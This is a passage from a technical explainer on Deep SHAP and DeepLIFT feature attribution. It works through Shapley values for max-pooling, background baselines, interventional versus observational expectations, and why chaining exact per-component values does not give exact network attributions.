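with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(2,1)$. The hidden units rise from 0 to 5 and 4, and the output rises from 0 to 5. In the output component's game, $y_1$ adds 5 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 3. The other unit, $y_2$, adds 4 or 0, so its value is 2. The multipliers are therefore $\tfrac35$ and $\tfrac24$.

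Each hidden unit is a weighted sum of the inputs, so its multipliers are its weights. The chain rule gives multipliers of $2 \times \tfrac35 = 1.2$ for $x_1$ and $1 \times \tfrac35 + 4 \times \tfrac12 = 2.6$ for $x_2$. Since $x_1$ rises by 2 and $x_2$ by 1, multiplying these by the changes in the inputs gives attributions of 2.4 and 2.6.

Either feature alone raises the output to 4, and both together raise it to 5, so each has an exact Shapley value of 2.5. At maximum functions, DeepLIFT used the ordinary gradient, which assigns all the credit to the hidden unit with the larger value.

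| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, with the gradient at the maximum | 4 | 1 |
| Deep SHAP | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Shapley values | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Here, solving the maximum exactly removes most of DeepLIFT's error. The remaining 0.1 comes from the chain rule.

### Which components have a solution?

Deep SHAP is fast only if there is a formula for each component's Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee name three kinds of component with such a formula: linear functions, activation functions with one input, and max pooling.

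Deep SHAP changes nothing for linear components and single-input activation functions, because their Shapley values give the same multipliers as DeepLIFT's Linear and Rescale rules. In a network built only from these parts, Deep SHAP and DeepLIFT with Rescale give identical attributions for the same baseline.

This result depends on how the network is divided into components. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at $(3,1)$, treating the subtraction and the ReLU as separate components gives 3 and −1, while treating them as a single component with two inputs gives the exact values, 2.5 and −0.5. Larger components therefore leave less room for chain-rule error, but they also have more inputs, and their Shapley values soon require too much computation. Lundberg and Lee suggest solving components with few inputs by weighted regression, which requires computation that grows as $2^M + M^3$ for $M$ inputs.

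NIPS 2017, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, published the referees' reports. One referee objected to this suggestion because a single unit can have thousands of inputs. Even for small components, the referee found it unclear whether the regression could run on a graphics processor without losing the speed that makes DeepLIFT attractive. The referee called the whole section on Deep SHAP "problematic" but recommended accepting the paper for its other contributions. Another referee asked for a step-by-step account of how to change DeepLIFT's algorithm.

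In the 2022 journal version of their paper, Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg and Lee, write that Deep SHAP was originally introduced so briefly and informally that it is difficult to know exactly how it differs from DeepLIFT. They adopt a minimal reading, in which Deep SHAP is the Rescale rule with an average baseline. This reading leaves out the maximum, the only component for which the 2017 paper had a new rule.

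### Sharing a maximum

Convolutional networks often contain max-pooling layers, which shrink an image by keeping only the largest activation in each small patch. Shrikumar and colleagues listed how to handle these layers as one of their open questions. They avoided the problem in their digit network by replacing pooling with convolutions that skip positions.

Lundberg and Lee illustrate their answer with three men who take a quiz and together win a dollar for each correct answer the top scorer gives. The men get 5, 4 and 0 right, so they win \$5. The third man never raises the maximum, so only the order in which the other two join matters. If the top scorer joins first, he adds \$5 and the second-best adds nothing. If the second-best joins first, he adds \$4 and the top scorer adds \$1. Averaged over both orders, the three men contribute \$3, \$2 and \$0.

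There is also a way to see this without listing orders. Either of the first two men could have won the first four dollars, so they share them equally. Only the best player could have won the fifth. For inputs sorted from largest to smallest, $x_1 \ge x_2 \ge \cdots \ge x_M$, with a common baseline $r$ that lies below them all, the same reasoning gives

$$\phi_k = \sum_{j=k}^{M} \frac{x_j - x_{j+1}}{j}, \qquad x_{M+1} = r.$$

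The inputs large enough to reach a given slice of the output share that slice equally. Economists use this rule to divide the cost of a runway among aircraft that need different lengths.

Lundberg and Lee arrive at the values by another route. They sort the inputs and calculate the probability that each one raises the maximum above each of the others. When input $k$ comes on, it adds $x_k - x_j$ if $x_j$ is the largest input already on. For a smaller input $j$, this happens when $j$ comes first and $k$ second among the $j$ largest inputs, which has a probability of $1/(j(j-1))$. With a probability of $1/M$, no other input is on yet and $k$ adds its whole change. Together,

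$$\phi_k = \frac{x_k - r}{M} + \sum_{j=k+1}^{M} \frac{x_k - x_j}{j(j-1)}.$$

For the best player this is $\tfrac53 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac56 = 3$. There is one term for each pair of inputs, so the work grows as $M^2$ instead of $M2^M$. The formula with slices is even faster because it needs only one pass through the inputs after sorting.

Both formulas assume that all inputs have the same baseline value. The NIPS referee found that the algorithm in the submitted paper relied on this assumption without checking it. Suppose $a$ rises from 9 to 10 and $b$ from 0 to 6. The maximum rises from 9 to 10, and $b$ never affects it, so the Shapley values are 1 and 0. The submitted algorithm gave $b$ a value of 3, three times the change in the output. The referee later wrote that the authors had corrected the problem.

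This case isn't unusual. Neighbouring positions in a convolutional layer usually start from the same activation when the baseline is a plain black image, but they generally don't when it is a photograph. The reasoning about slices still works in the referee's example, because the maximum is at least 9 for every coalition and only $a$ can raise it from 9 to 10.

### Do people divide credit this way?

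Lundberg and Lee also argued that Shapley values match human judgement. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked them to divide credit in two simple cases.

Thirty people divided a sickness score between the two symptoms of a patient with a fever and a cough. The score is 5 for a patient with only one of the symptoms, 2 for both, and 0 for neither. Another 52 people read the story of the three men and divided the \$5 among them. In both cases the most common answer matched the Shapley values, which are 1 and 1 for the symptoms and 3, 2 and 0 for the men. Lundberg and Lee report much weaker agreement for DeepLIFT, which they applied only to the maximum, and for LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around the input.

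The sickness score is a weak test because the two symptoms play identical roles. Any method that treats them alike and divides up the whole score must give each of them 1. Agreement on this score is evidence against methods whose attributions don't add up to the right total, but it doesn't favour Shapley values over other methods whose attributions do.

The quiz is more informative because it counts against giving the whole prize to the winner. But it can't distinguish the Shapley value from the simpler idea of paying each man in proportion to his score. Proportional shares would be \$2.78, \$2.22 and nothing, which round to \$3, \$2 and \$0, so people who split the prize this way and rounded would have given the "Shapley" answer. Scores of 5, 1 and 0 would have distinguished the two, since the Shapley values are then \$4.50 and \$0.50, and the proportional shares are about \$4.17 and \$0.83.

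The NIPS referee thought the examples had "been chosen to favor SHAP" and described one that might count against it. If a pattern detector outputs zero for random noise, a person might say no pixel mattered. The pixels' Shapley values can still be nonzero, as they were for the inactive motif detector.

Neither survey involved a neural network. At most, the results suggest that people find the exact Shapley values of a small function reasonable. They provide no evidence about Deep SHAP's attributions, which combine values from many components and can differ from the exact Shapley values.

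### The argument from uniqueness

Lundberg and Lee give a theoretical reason for adapting DeepLIFT. Their uniqueness theorem rests on a property that they call consistency. Suppose that a model changes from $f$ to $f'$, and that feature $i$ now adds at least as much to every coalition as it did before:

$$v'(S \cup \{i\}) - v'(S) \;\ge\; v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \quad \text{for all } S.$$

Consistency requires that the attribution of $i$ doesn't fall when the model changes to rely more on $i$. This is reasonable, since a drop would mislead the developer who made the change. The economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only attribution that satisfies consistency, efficiency and symmetry.

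DeepLIFT already satisfies efficiency and assigns zero attribution to unchanged features. Lundberg and Lee therefore conclude that DeepLIFT lacks consistency, that only Shapley values would provide this property, and that DeepLIFT's attributions should be brought closer to Shapley values.

The first part of this is right, but the theorem applies to Deep SHAP as well. A method that differs from the Shapley value on even one network must violate one of the conditions somewhere. In Deep SHAP's case, consistency fails even when every component's values are exact. Compare two networks that both compute the larger of two numbers:

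$$\max(x_1, x_2) \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

With a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(5,4)$, Deep SHAP gives the exact Shapley values, 3 and 2, for the first network, which is a single maximum unit. In the second network, the ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The ReLU therefore contributes 5 to the attribution for $x_1$ and −4 to the attribution for $x_2$. The direct connection from $x_2$ adds 4, so the final attributions are 5 and 0.

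The two networks give the same output for every input, so each feature adds the same amount to every coalition in both. The inequality in the consistency condition therefore holds in both directions, so the attributions must be equal. But rewriting the first network as the second lowers the attribution of $x_2$ from 2 to 0.

Attributions close to the Shapley values are still useful. If every attribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the exact value, then a change of model that should raise an attribution or leave it the same can lower it by at most $2\varepsilon$. But the case for Deep SHAP then depends on the size of its errors, which the uniqueness theorem does not bound.

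### Chaining whole models

The chain rule also applies to components that aren't units of a neural network. In the 2022 paper, Chen and colleagues apply it to entire models that feed into one another, and call the result Generalized DeepSHAP, or G-DeepSHAP. For example, a bank might decide on a loan with a model that takes a fraud score from one company and a credit score from another. Explaining the decision in terms of the two scores wouldn't help an applicant much, because the scores are opaque too.

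Their *generalised rescale rule* works backwards from the last model. Let one model in the series have inputs $u_l$ and outputs $v_j$, and let $\psi(v_j)$ be the credit that $v_j$ has already received for the final prediction. The rule gives input $u_l$ the credit

$$\psi(u_l) = \sum_j \hat\phi_l(v_j)\,\frac{\psi(v_j)}{\Delta v_j},$$

where $\hat\phi_l(v_j)$ is the share of $u_l$ in the change of $v_j$. Suppose that the fraud score receives 4 points of credit for the bank's decision and differs from its baseline by 0.2. If the age of the applicant's oldest account explains 0.15 of that difference, it gets $0.15 \times 4/0.2 = 3$ points.

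Each model can use whichever attribution method suits it, as long as the attributions add up to the model's change in output. Chen and colleagues use exact Shapley values for linear models, the Rescale rule for neural networks and TreeSHAP for decision trees. TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact Shapley values.

The companies don't have to show each other their models. The bank explains its decision in terms of the two scores and sends each company the credit for its score. The company then divides that credit among its features. They only need to agree on a common set of baselines. Chen and colleagues simulated this arrangement with data on applicants for home equity loans. A tree model with three features stood in for the fraud score, a neural network with nine features for the credit score, and a second tree model for the bank. Passing the credit back showed that the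 fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on how recently they missed payments.

The last link in the chain can also be the loss function, which measures how wrong a prediction is. The attributions then show which features cause errors. Chen and colleagues trained a tree model to predict deaths from health surveys, then recorded body weight in pounds instead of kilograms in part of the test data. The loss attributions clearly exposed the mistake among people who had died, but not among survivors. The model treated a higher weight as protective, so the inflated weights made its correct predictions for survivors more confident.

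The G-DeepSHAP paper describes the method as biased and recommends it mainly for debugging and for finding leads to study further. For high-stakes decisions, it favors exact methods or models simple enough to understand directly. Credit scoring, the paper's main example, is a high-stakes decision, but the paper notes that neither alternative is feasible when the models belong to different companies.

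### The two proofs and a division by zero

Chen and colleagues prove that the generalised rescale rule preserves efficiency at every stage. The proof follows the same steps as the one for DeepLIFT's chain rule. The shares in each output $v_j$ add up to $\Delta v_j$, which cancels the $\Delta v_j$ in the denominator, so a model's inputs receive as much total credit as its outputs had. The last model's attributions add up to the change in the final prediction, so by induction each earlier model's attributions do too.

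They also prove that the rule gives exact Shapley values if every model in the series is linear. In that case, the rule works like DeepLIFT's chain rule in a linear network, because the ratio of credit to change is DeepLIFT's multiplier.

Both proofs cancel $\Delta v_j$, which is invalid when $\Delta v_j$ is zero. In that case Chen and colleagues set the ratio to zero. Efficiency still holds if an unchanged output has no credit to pass on, which is true for the three attribution methods they use, although the proof omits this condition. But the attributions may no longer equal the Shapley values. If a network computes $y = x_1 - x_2$ through one hidden unit, that unit stays at zero when both features rise from 0 to 1. Both features then get zero credit, although their Shapley values are 1 and −1. DeepLIFT avoids this error at linear units because it passes back multipliers instead of credit.

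This workaround fails for decision trees because a tree's output moves in steps, so it has no useful slope to store when its input stays the same. Trees also make unchanged values more common. For example, a fraud score from a small set of trees can take only a limited number of values, so two applicants may get exactly the same score for opposite reasons. The rule then gives no credit to any of the features behind that score, even if some raised it and others lowered it by the same amount.

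## Should an input be compared with an average input or with many inputs?

Deep SHAP should compare an input with many others, one at a time, and average the resulting attributions. Lundberg and Lee originally used the average input as a single baseline, which is generally right only for a linear model. Chen and colleagues corrected this in 2019. Deep SHAP now estimates the right quantity, but the estimates are still approximate, and users must decide which inputs to compare with and how many.

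### From a conditional expectation to one baseline

Lundberg and Lee start from the average output over the data, given that the features in a coalition $S$ have their actual values. They then simplify it in two steps:

$$\begin{aligned}
v(S) &= E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] \\
&\approx E\bigl[f(x_S;\, X_{N \setminus S})\bigr] && \text{(independent features)} \\
&\approx f\bigl(x_S;\, E[X_{N \setminus S}]\bigr) && \text{(linear model)}
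\end{aligned}$$

Here $X$ is an input drawn at random from the data. The first line requires the distribution of the absent features given the present ones, which is usually unknown. If the features are independent, we can draw the absent ones from the data without regard to the present ones. If the model is also linear, we can replace the absent features with their means, as in Linear SHAP, and run the model only once.

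The last line is a single-baseline game with the baseline $E[X]$, which is how Lundberg and Lee connect SHAP values with DeepLIFT.

Assuming linearity doesn't suit a method meant for non-linear networks, since even a single ReLU breaks the assumption. Suppose $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the data consist of −2 and 2, and we want to explain the input 2. The mean of the data is 0, so using it as the baseline gives $x$ an attribution of $2 - 0 = 2$. But the average output over the data is $(0 + 2)/2 = 1$, so $x$ raises the output by only 1 above the average. Comparing the input with each data point separately gives attributions of 2 for the baseline −2 and 0 for the baseline 2, which average to 1.

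The mean baseline can even get the sign wrong. At $x = 0.5$ it gives an attribution of 0.5, although the output is below average and the correct attribution is −0.5. The error arises because $f(E[X])$, the output at the average input, differs from $E[f(X)]$, the average output. Dependence between features and DeepLIFT's chain rule can't be responsible, because there is only one feature.

An average input may also describe something that doesn't exist. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* gives the example of a feature for sex, whose mean describes a person who is half female and half male. A network has no training data for such a person.

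### Why averaging over baselines is correct

Let $B$ be a background set, and for each baseline $b$ in it let $v_b(S) = f(x_S;\, b_{N \setminus S})$ be the single-baseline game. The game for the whole background set averages these:

$$v_B(S) = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} v_b(S)$$

Put this into the Shapley formula, and write $w_S$ for the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before feature $i$:

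$$\begin{aligned}
\phi_i(v_B) &= \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_S \,\bigl[v_B(S \cup \{i\}) - v_B(S)\bigr] \\
&= \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} \; \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_S \,\bigl[v_b(S \cup \{i\}) - v_b(S)\bigr] \\
&= \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} \phi_i(v_b)
\end{aligned}$$

Chen and colleagues proved this theorem using only the linearity of the Shapley value, so it holds for any model. The attributions add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over the background set. Shrikumar and colleagues had already suggested averaging over several baselines as a heuristic, which the theorem justifies.

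The average must be over attributions, not multipliers. In the ReLU example, the multiplier is $\tfrac24$ for the baseline −2. For the baseline 2, the input doesn't change, so DeepLIFT uses the derivative, which is 1. Multiplying the average multiplier, 0.75, by the average change, 2, would give 1.5, but the average attribution is 1.

The theorem is about exact Shapley values. Deep SHAP replaces each $\phi_i(v_b)$ with an estimate, and the error of the average is the average of the errors. Take $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at $(3,1)$ again, now with two baselines, and treat the subtraction and the ReLU as separate components:

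| Baseline | Deep SHAP | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 3 and −1 | 2.5 and −0.5 |
| $(0, 4)$ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Average of the two | 2 and 0 | 1.75 and 0.25 |

Both averages have the correct total of 2, but Deep SHAP assigns all of it to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. With the mean baseline, $(0, 2)$, it would have assigned them 1.5 and 0.5, which is just as far from the correct 1.75 and 0.25. Removing the error from the mean baseline doesn't always bring the result closer, because that error can partly offset the one from the chain rule. Chain-rule errors from different baselines can also have opposite signs and cancel, but a larger background set doesn't guarantee this.

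### Interventional and observational expectations

Averaging over baselines corrects the second of Lundberg and Lee's two simplifications but keeps the first, that features are independent. The 2019 theorem is stated in terms of "the true SHAP values", which Lundberg and Lee defined with the conditional expectation, but the second line of the proof replaces this with a different expectation. The two expectations are equal if the features are independent, but not in general.

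The observational, or conditional, expectation $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ fills in the absent features with values that fit the present ones. The interventional, or marginal, expectation $E[f(x_S;\, X_{N \setminus S})]$ sets the present features to their actual values and draws the absent ones independently of them. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) treat this as a causal intervention on the numbers that enter the model, not on the person or object they describe.

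Deep SHAP estimates the interventional version. It uses the same background set for every coalition $S$, so the proof can exchange the two sums. Under the observational version, the suitable baselines would change with $S$.

An extreme example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half, and that a model computes

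$$f = x_1 + 100\,(x_1 - x_2).$$

On real data the second term is always zero. For the input $(1,1)$, the interventional Shapley values are 50.5 and −50. The observational values are 0.25 each, because learning either feature reveals the other and therefore the output. Both pairs add up to 0.5. Replacing 100 with larger numbers would widen the gap between the interventional and observational values without limit. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a feature's reported Shapley value is underdetermined unless the researcher names the value function.

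Chen and colleagues prefer the interventional version for two reasons. One is that it identifies the features the model actually uses. In a mortality model that didn't use body mass index, observational values still gave the index high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. Someone debugging the model couldn't tell from these values which features it used. In the example above, the large interventional values would alert a developer to a term that could do great damage if the two features stopped varying together.

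Their other, practical reason is that the interventional expectation has one accepted estimation method, which fills in values from a background set, while the observational expectation has many, and they give different results. Few people in the data will match a present feature such as a height of 5.879 feet, and perhaps only the person being explained will match several such features. Researchers therefore fit further models to predict the absent features or the output, and the quality of these models is hard to check. Sundararajan and Najmi also found observational values highly sensitive to sparse data.

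The argument for the observational version is based on the data rather than the model's formula. If a lender's model doesn't use a protected characteristic but relies on something closely correlated with it, observational values can reveal this, while interventional values give the characteristic zero. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that baseline and interventional methods put too much weight on a model's algebraic structure and too little on the statistical structure of the data. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the observational version standard, but says the distribution this version requires is typically unknown.

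The interventional version is better for finding out what a network computes, and the theorem makes it a natural target for Deep SHAP. However accurate its estimates are, Deep SHAP is the wrong tool if the goal is to learn what can be inferred about the output from a feature.

### Mixed inputs that resemble no real data

Interventional values depend on the model's output for mixtures of two inputs, and some mixtures are impossible. For example, combining a tall adult's height with a small child's weight describes a person who would not appear in any training data. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for observational values, argues that a model's output for such mixtures matters little in practice and that the resulting values can mislead when features depend strongly on each other.

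One reply is to choose baselines that resemble the input. Chen and colleagues suggest that baselines from a suitable subpopulation could produce fewer unrealistic mixtures. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) similarly explains unusual readings using background samples chosen by a weighted measure of similarity to the reading. The explanation then covers why a reading differs from its closest neighbours, rather than from normal consumption.

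*RelShap* (2026) goes further and excludes invalid combinations from both the background data and the coalitions. Deep SHAP could use such a background set but not a restricted list of coalitions, because it never evaluates coalitions one by one.

Deep SHAP with the Rescale rule runs the network only on the actual input and on each baseline, all of which can be real data, and never on a mixed input. Strange outputs at impossible points therefore can't affect its attributions directly. But the interventional Shapley values that Deep SHAP estimates do include those outputs, so its attributions may not reflect strange behaviour at those points. That omission is not much of a defence, because the objection applies to the Shapley values themselves.

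### Black objects and a black baseline

With a black baseline image, black pixels get no attribution, even if the network recognises an object by its black outline.

Chen and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained a convolutional network that classified 75.56% of the test images correctly, then explained its output for pictures of a black plane, a black horse and a black ostrich. They compared attributions from a single black baseline with attributions averaged over 1,000 random training images.

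Dark pixels received little attribution with the black baseline, although there were many of them. They received a large share with 1,000 baselines, and the objects stood out. The same thing happened with integrated gradients and with IME, a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling coalitions, so the cause must be the baseline rather than DeepLIFT's chain rule.

This is good evidence against a black baseline for black objects, but Chen and colleagues judged the new attributions by eye and didn't compare them with exact values. They also didn't test the average image, the baseline proposed in the 2017 paper. With that baseline, regions that happen to match the average image would get too little credit instead. With many varied baselines, a pixel is unlikely to match them all.

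### An older man compared with other older men

We can also deliberately change the background set to ask a different question. Chen and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers to predict whether people in a US health survey would die within 15 years. If we pick one person who died and one who survived, the network gives the first a higher risk about 87% of the time.

They explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man twice, comparing him with a different group each time. His age and sex mattered a great deal in the comparison with 1,000 people from the whole training set, because that group included many women and younger people. In the comparison with 1,000 men over 60, the effect of sex disappeared, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more.

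The effect of sex had to disappear, as the effect of the loan applicant's age did, because every baseline was the same sex as the man. The reason for the change in the effect of physical activity is less obvious. The published paper suggests that activity may prolong active life particularly in older people. The preprint gave the simpler explanation that older people are less active on average, and an active man differs more from inactive baselines.

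The example in the 2019 paper was a 67-year-old man. His age and sex gave him a high predicted risk compared with the general population, but he might have had no cause for concern compared with men over 60. Doctors would usually find the second comparison more useful.

To choose such groups automatically, Chen and colleagues used k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points around their averages, to sort the training data into eight clusters by age and sex. They then explained each person's prediction by comparing that person with members of the same cluster. They recommend clustering on important features that people can't change.

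They tested this on 1,137 men aged 62 to 75 by replacing each man's most important features with the group's averages and recording how much the prediction changed. Attributions that used the men's own group as the baseline predicted these changes much better than those that used the general population. But the test favours that baseline because the replacement values came from the same group. The result confirms that the attributions measure what they were intended to measure, but it doesn't show that the group is a better baseline in general.

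The mix of outcomes in the background set also affects the attributions. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) proposes a way to balance the classes when Deep SHAP explains clinical predictions. If few patients die, a random background set consists mostly of survivors. A balanced set has a different average output, so the attributions must add up to a different total.

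### How many baselines are enough?

Deep SHAP compares the input with each baseline separately, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the size of the background set. A small random set needs less computation, but another random set of the same size may give different attributions.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, tested Deep SHAP with background sets of different sizes. They used 44,918 intensive-care admissions and a network with two hidden layers that predicted which patients would die. For each size, they drew 100 random background sets and used each one to explain the same 13,476 admissions. They recorded how much the attributions varied and how well the overall rankings of the features agreed across the sets.

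| Background size | Variance for age, summed over admissions | Agreement on which quarter of the ranking features belong to | Agreement on order within quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 153.31 | 0.868 | 0.432 |
| 500 | 22.16 | 0.904 | 0.557 |
| 1,000 | 11.21 | 0.924 | 0.644 |

Both measures of agreement would be 1 for identical rankings. A hundred baselines, the number the SHAP package's documentation suggests, were enough to place most features in roughly the right part of the ranking, but even 1,000 weren't enough to determine their exact order. The top and bottom of the ranking were more stable than the middle. Chen and colleagues report consistent attributions with 1,000 baselines. That is compatible with an unstable order, because features with nearly equal attributions can swap places after a very small change.

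Rankings for individual predictions can be even less stable. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeatedly explained the same predictions with new background samples, using Kernel SHAP and a similar sampling method, not Deep SHAP. For a tabular transformer on a credit dataset with ten features, the three most important features changed in 49% of comparisons between runs with 100 background rows, and in 19% with 1,600.

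Explanations could be unstable even when the prediction was confident. Kernel SHAP had a large enough budget to evaluate all 1,024 coalitions for this dataset, so most of the variation probably came from the background rows. Deep SHAP would have the same problem, since even exact Shapley values change with the background set.

A common way to save computation is to replace the data with a few cluster averages from k-means. Hwang and colleagues found that this made the results much more repeatable but also moved them further from the full-data results. For a decision tree on the credit data, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons with cluster averages, compared with 6% with random rows. Cluster averages partly bring back the error of the mean baseline. With a single cluster, the background is the average input that Lundberg and Lee used in 2017. Chen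 and colleagues also use k-means, but they avoid this error by using real people from a cluster as baselines rather than the cluster's average.

A better way to save computation is to choose real rows more carefully. The error from random sampling falls only with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it from 10% to 1% takes a hundred times as many rows. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) uses kernel thinning, an algorithm that picks a subset whose distribution closely matches that of the full data. Kernel thinning often reached the same error as random sampling with a half to a third as many rows.

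Thinning reduces the instability but doesn't remove it. In Hwang and colleagues' test on the credit data, the most important feature differed in 32% of comparisons between runs with 100 thinned rows, compared with 43% for random rows. Chen and colleagues recommend repeating an explanation with different background samples to check that it stays the same. This detects a background set that is too small, but not an error in the chain rule, which can be the same in every run.

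## Why do exact values for the parts not give exact values for the network?

Exact Shapley values for each component don't guarantee exact values for the network, because Shapley values don't obey a chain rule in general. A component's Shapley values average over coalitions of its own inputs. The next non-linear unit can respond differently to each of those coalitions, but averaging discards that information. Ancona and colleagues pointed out this problem in 2019 for RevealCancel and Deep SHAP, which approximate Shapley values at each layer independently and then combine them with a chain rule.

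### A maximum followed by a threshold

Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\max(x_1, x_2) - 1\bigr)$$

with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(2,1)$. The maximum rises from 0 to 2, and its Shapley values are 1.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. Dividing by the features' changes gives multipliers of 0.75 and 0.5. The ReLU's input then rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is $\tfrac12$. Each component's values are exact. Chaining them gives $x_1$ an attribution of $2 \times 0.75 \times \tfrac12 = 0.75$ and $x_2$ an attribution of $1 \times 0.5 \times \tfrac12 = 0.25$.

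Running the whole function on every coalition gives a different answer:

| Features switched on | Maximum | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 2 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 1 |

Switching on $x_2$ never changes the output, so $x_2$ is a null player. The Shapley values are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, but Deep SHAP gives $x_2$ a quarter of the credit.

The ReLU responds only above 1, so the maximum's rise from 0 to 1 has no effect on the output, and its rise from 1 to 2 produces all of it. Because $x_2$ is 1, it can contribute only to the first half of the rise. But the ReLU's multiplier of $\tfrac12$ applies equally to both halves, so $x_2$ receives credit for raising the maximum to a level where the output is still zero.

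Checking efficiency can't reveal this error, because 0.75 and 0.25 add up to 1, as do 1 and 0. For any baseline, Deep SHAP's attributions and the Shapley values have the same total, so the errors always add up to zero. Adding up the credit at stages inside the network doesn't help either, because Chen and colleagues' proof of efficiency covers every stage of the backward pass, including those where credit has already been misassigned.

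### What the chain rule leaves out

The size of the error has a simple formula if the features reach the output through a single hidden unit $h$. Switch on feature $i$ in a random order. Let $\delta$ be the change that it causes in $h$, and let $s$ be the average slope of the rest of the network over that change. The output then changes by $s\,\delta$, so the feature's Shapley value is the average of $s\,\delta$ over all orders. The chain rule uses the average of $\delta$ alone and multiplies it by one fixed slope, $m = \Delta z/\Delta h$, measured between the baseline and the input. The difference is

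$$m\,E[\delta] - E[s\,\delta] = E\bigl[(m - s)\,\delta\bigr].$$

In the example, $x_1$ raises the maximum by 2 if it comes first, with an average slope of $\tfrac12$, and by 1 if it comes second, with a slope of 1. The rise times the slope is 1 in both orders, so the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 1. The chain rule instead multiplies the average rise, 1.5, by $\tfrac12$, which gives 0.75. If the rest of the network is linear, $s$ always equals $m$ and the error disappears. In a non-linear network, the error disappears only if the differences between $s$ and $m$ happen to cancel.

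A further problem with several hidden units is that the game at the output can involve hidden states that no coalition of features produces. In the earlier example with $y_1 = 2x_1 + x_2$, $y_2 = 4x_2$ and $z = \max(y_1, y_2)$ at $(2,1)$, Deep SHAP switched on the hidden units one at a time, so the output component's game included the states $(5,0)$ and $(0,4)$. These states can't occur, because $x_2$ feeds both units. Switching on $x_1$ alone gives $(4,0)$, and $x_2$ alone gives $(1,4)$. The values for the output component were exact for a game slightly different from the one the features define, which is why an error of 0.1 remained.

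Ancona and colleagues' method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), is designed to keep some of the information that the chain rule drops. For random coalitions of a given size, it passes the mean and variance of the activations through the network, once with the feature and once without it. Each non-linear unit then receives a distribution of activations instead of a single pair. DASP is still biased, because it treats the inputs of each layer as independent, which they generally aren't after the first layer. It is also slower. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, it needs between $n$ and roughly $n^2$ evaluations of the network for $n$ features.

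### One function, two sets of attributions

Deep SHAP can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, as it did for the two versions of the maximum. The function in the first example can also apply the ReLU before the maximum:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\max(x_1 - 1,\; x_2 - 1)\bigr) = \max\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1),\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)\bigr)$$

On the right-hand side, $x_2$ passes through its own ReLU, whose output stays at 0 when $x_2$ rises to 1. Deep SHAP now assigns 0 to $x_2$ and 1 to $x_1$, which is exactly right. Moving a max-pooling layer from one side of a ReLU layer to the other makes the same change in a convolutional network. The network's predictions stay the same, but Deep SHAP's explanations of them can change.

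Sundararajan and colleagues showed in 2017 that DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance by using two networks without a maximum. Both output zero if $x_1$ is less than 1, and otherwise both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$, so they agree everywhere. With their input of $(3,1)$ and baseline of $(0,0)$, the Rescale rule gives:

| Network | Rescale | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
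| $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ | 2 and −1 | 1.5 and −0.5 |

In the first network, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so both features' contributions shrink by half. In the second, the constant is inside the inner ReLU with $x_1$, and that ReLU's multiplier is $\tfrac23$. The outer ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1 and only the contribution of $x_1$ shrinks. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

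RevealCancel also gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, but it isn't invariant in general. If we write the maximum in the first example as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, RevealCancel gives $x_2$ the same incorrect 0.25 as Deep SHAP, but it gives $x_2$ 0 if the network first applies a separate threshold to each feature.

Sundararajan and colleagues explain the failure by noting that gradients obey the chain rule and DeepLIFT's "discrete gradients" don't. The inequality that they print to show this is actually an equality, because the hidden unit's change cancels:

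$$\frac{\Delta f}{\Delta h} \cdot \frac{\Delta h}{\Delta g} = \frac{\Delta f}{\Delta g}$$

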